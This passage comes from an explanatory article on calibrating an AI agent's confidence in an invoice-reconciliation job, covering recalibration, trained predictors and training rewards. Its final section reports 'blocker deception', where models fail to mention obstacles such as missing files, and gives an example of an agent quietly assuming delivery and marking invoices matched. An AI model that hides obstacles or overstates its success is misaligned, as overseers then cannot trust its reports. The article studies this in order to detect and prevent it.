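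Multiplying the five figures gives 58%, which at least reflects the agent's doubt. But the product rule requires the chance that each step is right given that the earlier ones were, and the agent's figures may not be those chances. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that "March invoices" means invoices dated in March, and is sure of everything else. If it gives each of the five parts 90%, the product is 59%, but the true chance is 90%, because the product counts the same doubt five times.

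Overestimates too small to notice in a single step also compound over a long task. If the agent puts its chance of success at 99.9% for each of 100 steps and the true figure is 99%, multiplying its estimates gives a 90% chance of completing the task, but the actual chance is 37%.

It is better to ask the agent at each checkpoint how likely the whole task is to succeed, given everything so far, and to use only its latest estimate.

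### Repeated runs and trained predictors

The company can also run the job twice and see whether the results agree, which a program can check by comparing the suppliers' balances. Suppose that the bookkeeper does the job by hand whenever the two runs differ, and otherwise checks the result as usual. The value of this depends on how often the agent repeats its mistakes:

| Failures that recur identically in the second run | Cost per job |
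|---|---|
| None | $72 |
| Half | $165 |
| All | $257 |

These costs assume the same 90% success rate and $20,000 loss as before. If half of the failures recur, checking whether two runs agree saves about as much as using the agent's stated confidence did. METR's repeated runs suggest that many failures recur, but two failed runs may produce different wrong balances, and comparing them would then reveal the error. A pilot that saves the result of every run, not only whether it passed, would show how often this happens.

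When several runs disagree, a model can try to pick the best one. Suvarna and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 sets of 32 attempts by a small model. It picked a correct attempt 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect choice.

A separately trained predictor does without the agent's opinion. Zhang and colleagues recorded how probable the model had found each token that it wrote during a task. From these records they calculated 48 quantities, such as how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed from one step to the next. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict success. The table compares it with the agents' stated confidence on three sets of questions, from factual ones to very hard academic ones:

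| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, the predictor removed nearly all of the calibration error but was barely better at telling successes from failures. A company can therefore have much better calibrated estimates and still be hardly better at choosing which jobs to delegate.

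*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared predictors of success in nine combinations of model and task. Those that used the model's internal states did best in all nine, and those that used only the overall probability of its output were worst at telling successes from failures. A model's internal states may therefore hold more information about its chances than its stated confidence does. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those states, and may not get the token probabilities either. It can still train a simple predictor on visible features of the task, such as the number of invoices, the number of foreign suppliers and whether any documents are missing.

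### Recalibrating from a log

A company can correct an agent's overconfidence using a log of its past estimates and results. Suppose the agent estimates a 97% chance of success for the 70 jobs in the earlier example and 94% for the other 30. Both figures are above the break-even rate of 92.3%, so a company that believed them would delegate all 100 jobs. But in the log, jobs with a 97% estimate succeeded 94% of the time, and jobs with a 94% estimate succeeded only 80% of the time.

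With only two or three different estimates, the company can look up the success rate for each one. When the estimates vary more, it can fit a curve. The usual method, Platt scaling, turns a stated chance p into a corrected chance p′:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·x + B)), where x = ln(p / (1 − p))

A computer chooses A and B to fit the log. In this example, A is about 1.96 and B is about −4. A stated estimate of 96% then becomes 90%, and the company should delegate only when the agent's stated estimate is at least 96.5%.

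This correction changes the estimates but not their order, so it can't make them better at separating successes from failures. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2 Codex's reviews of finished work, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC before correction was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates could provide little information beyond the average success rate.

The log also has to record whether each job actually succeeded. Suppose the true success rates are 94% for the confident jobs and 80% for the others. If the final check catches only 40% of failures and the company counts every accepted result as a success, the log will show 98% and 92%. The outcomes should therefore come from a pilot with known answers or from an audit.

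Even 100 jobs is a small sample. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its success, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the confident jobs' success rate runs from 86% to 98%, so the company can't be sure that even those jobs are above the break-even rate. Asking for an estimate for each supplier would give 720 estimates from three years of records, but they would be less informative than 720 independent ones because suppliers in the same month share the same instructions and misunderstandings.

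Once the company delegates only the jobs the agent is confident about, it stops learning how well the agent does on the others. It can fix this by also running the agent on the months the bookkeeper does by hand and comparing the two results. This costs $7 a month.

A log from one kind of work may not apply to another. The predictor that Zhang and colleagues trained on factual questions worked just as well on another set of factual questions. But on graduate science questions, its calibration error was 0.30, three times that of a predictor trained on them. The company should start a new log when it gives the agent a new kind of job or changes the model.

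### What training rewards

Training may explain some of the overconfidence. If a model earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, it earns the same whether it gave the task 60% or 99%, so it has no reason to learn which is right. It also loses nothing by trying. Suppose instead that a failure costs k and declining costs nothing. Trying then pays only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, a model should attempt any task it has any chance of completing. In the invoice job, a failure loses about 12 times what a success saves, so the threshold is again 92.3%. A model trained with k = 0 has learned to attempt tasks even when its chance of success is below that threshold.

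Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to predict the outcome of a whole task at every step. The added reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c = p, so honesty pays best. On recorded runs of a shopping task, the AUROC was 0.50 before training and 0.56 after training on the task alone. With a calibration reward it rose to between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the formula.

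Some of that improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the number of steps and the length of the output alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80. Long runs tend to fail. But the trained confidence still reached 0.81 in the main experiment after Hathidara removed the influence of both measures. In a live test on simulated household tasks, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing success. The agent mostly learned to recognize tasks it would fail. It remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what the bookkeeper needs to know when the job is done.

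Large commercial models may respond differently, but the result suggests that overconfidence isn't inevitable and that training for success alone may not cure it.

A report such as "All suppliers successfully reconciled" sounds certain but contains no probability, so nobody can score it. The company should ask the agent for a numerical probability, or for one of a few fixed phrases whose success rates are recorded in the log.

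Even an accurate estimate can do harm if it makes the bookkeeper check less carefully. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but the invoice company has little room for error. If seeing "94%" lowered the bookkeeper's detection rate on confident jobs from 90% to 80%, the cost per job would rise from $157 to $270, more than doing it by hand. The company can avoid this by using the estimate to choose the jobs and hiding it from the bookkeeper until the check is finished.

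### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An estimate made at the end of a task also depends on the agent reporting what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, so a model can behave better in general and still be worse at reporting obstacles.

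In the invoice job, an agent that can't open a delivery note might assume that the goods arrived and mark the invoice as matched. The reconciliation then looks complete, so the bookkeeper doesn't know to phone the supplier. The company can require every report to list the files the agent couldn't open, the steps it skipped and the amounts it assumed, even when the list is empty. A program can then compare the list with the record of files the agent opened. To test this instruction, the company can remove one delivery note from each of 30 past months and count how often the agent reports that it's missing.

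An agent should mention an obstacle before working around it. A question that takes six minutes of the bookkeeper's time costs $5, while an error that spoils the job costs an average of $2,180. The agent should therefore ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure that it won't make such an error. No experiment described here suggests that an agent's estimates are accurate to a fifth of a percentage point, and an overconfident agent will ask too rarely.

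The company can avoid the problem with fixed rules that tell the agent to ask whenever a document is missing, two suppliers match a name, or a difference exceeds $20, however sure it is. For doubts that no rule covers, the agent can bring the bookkeeper its three least certain decisions in every job, so that the company uses its ranking and ignores its percentages. This extra review costs $15 a month and pays for itself if it prevents one failure in every 145 jobs.
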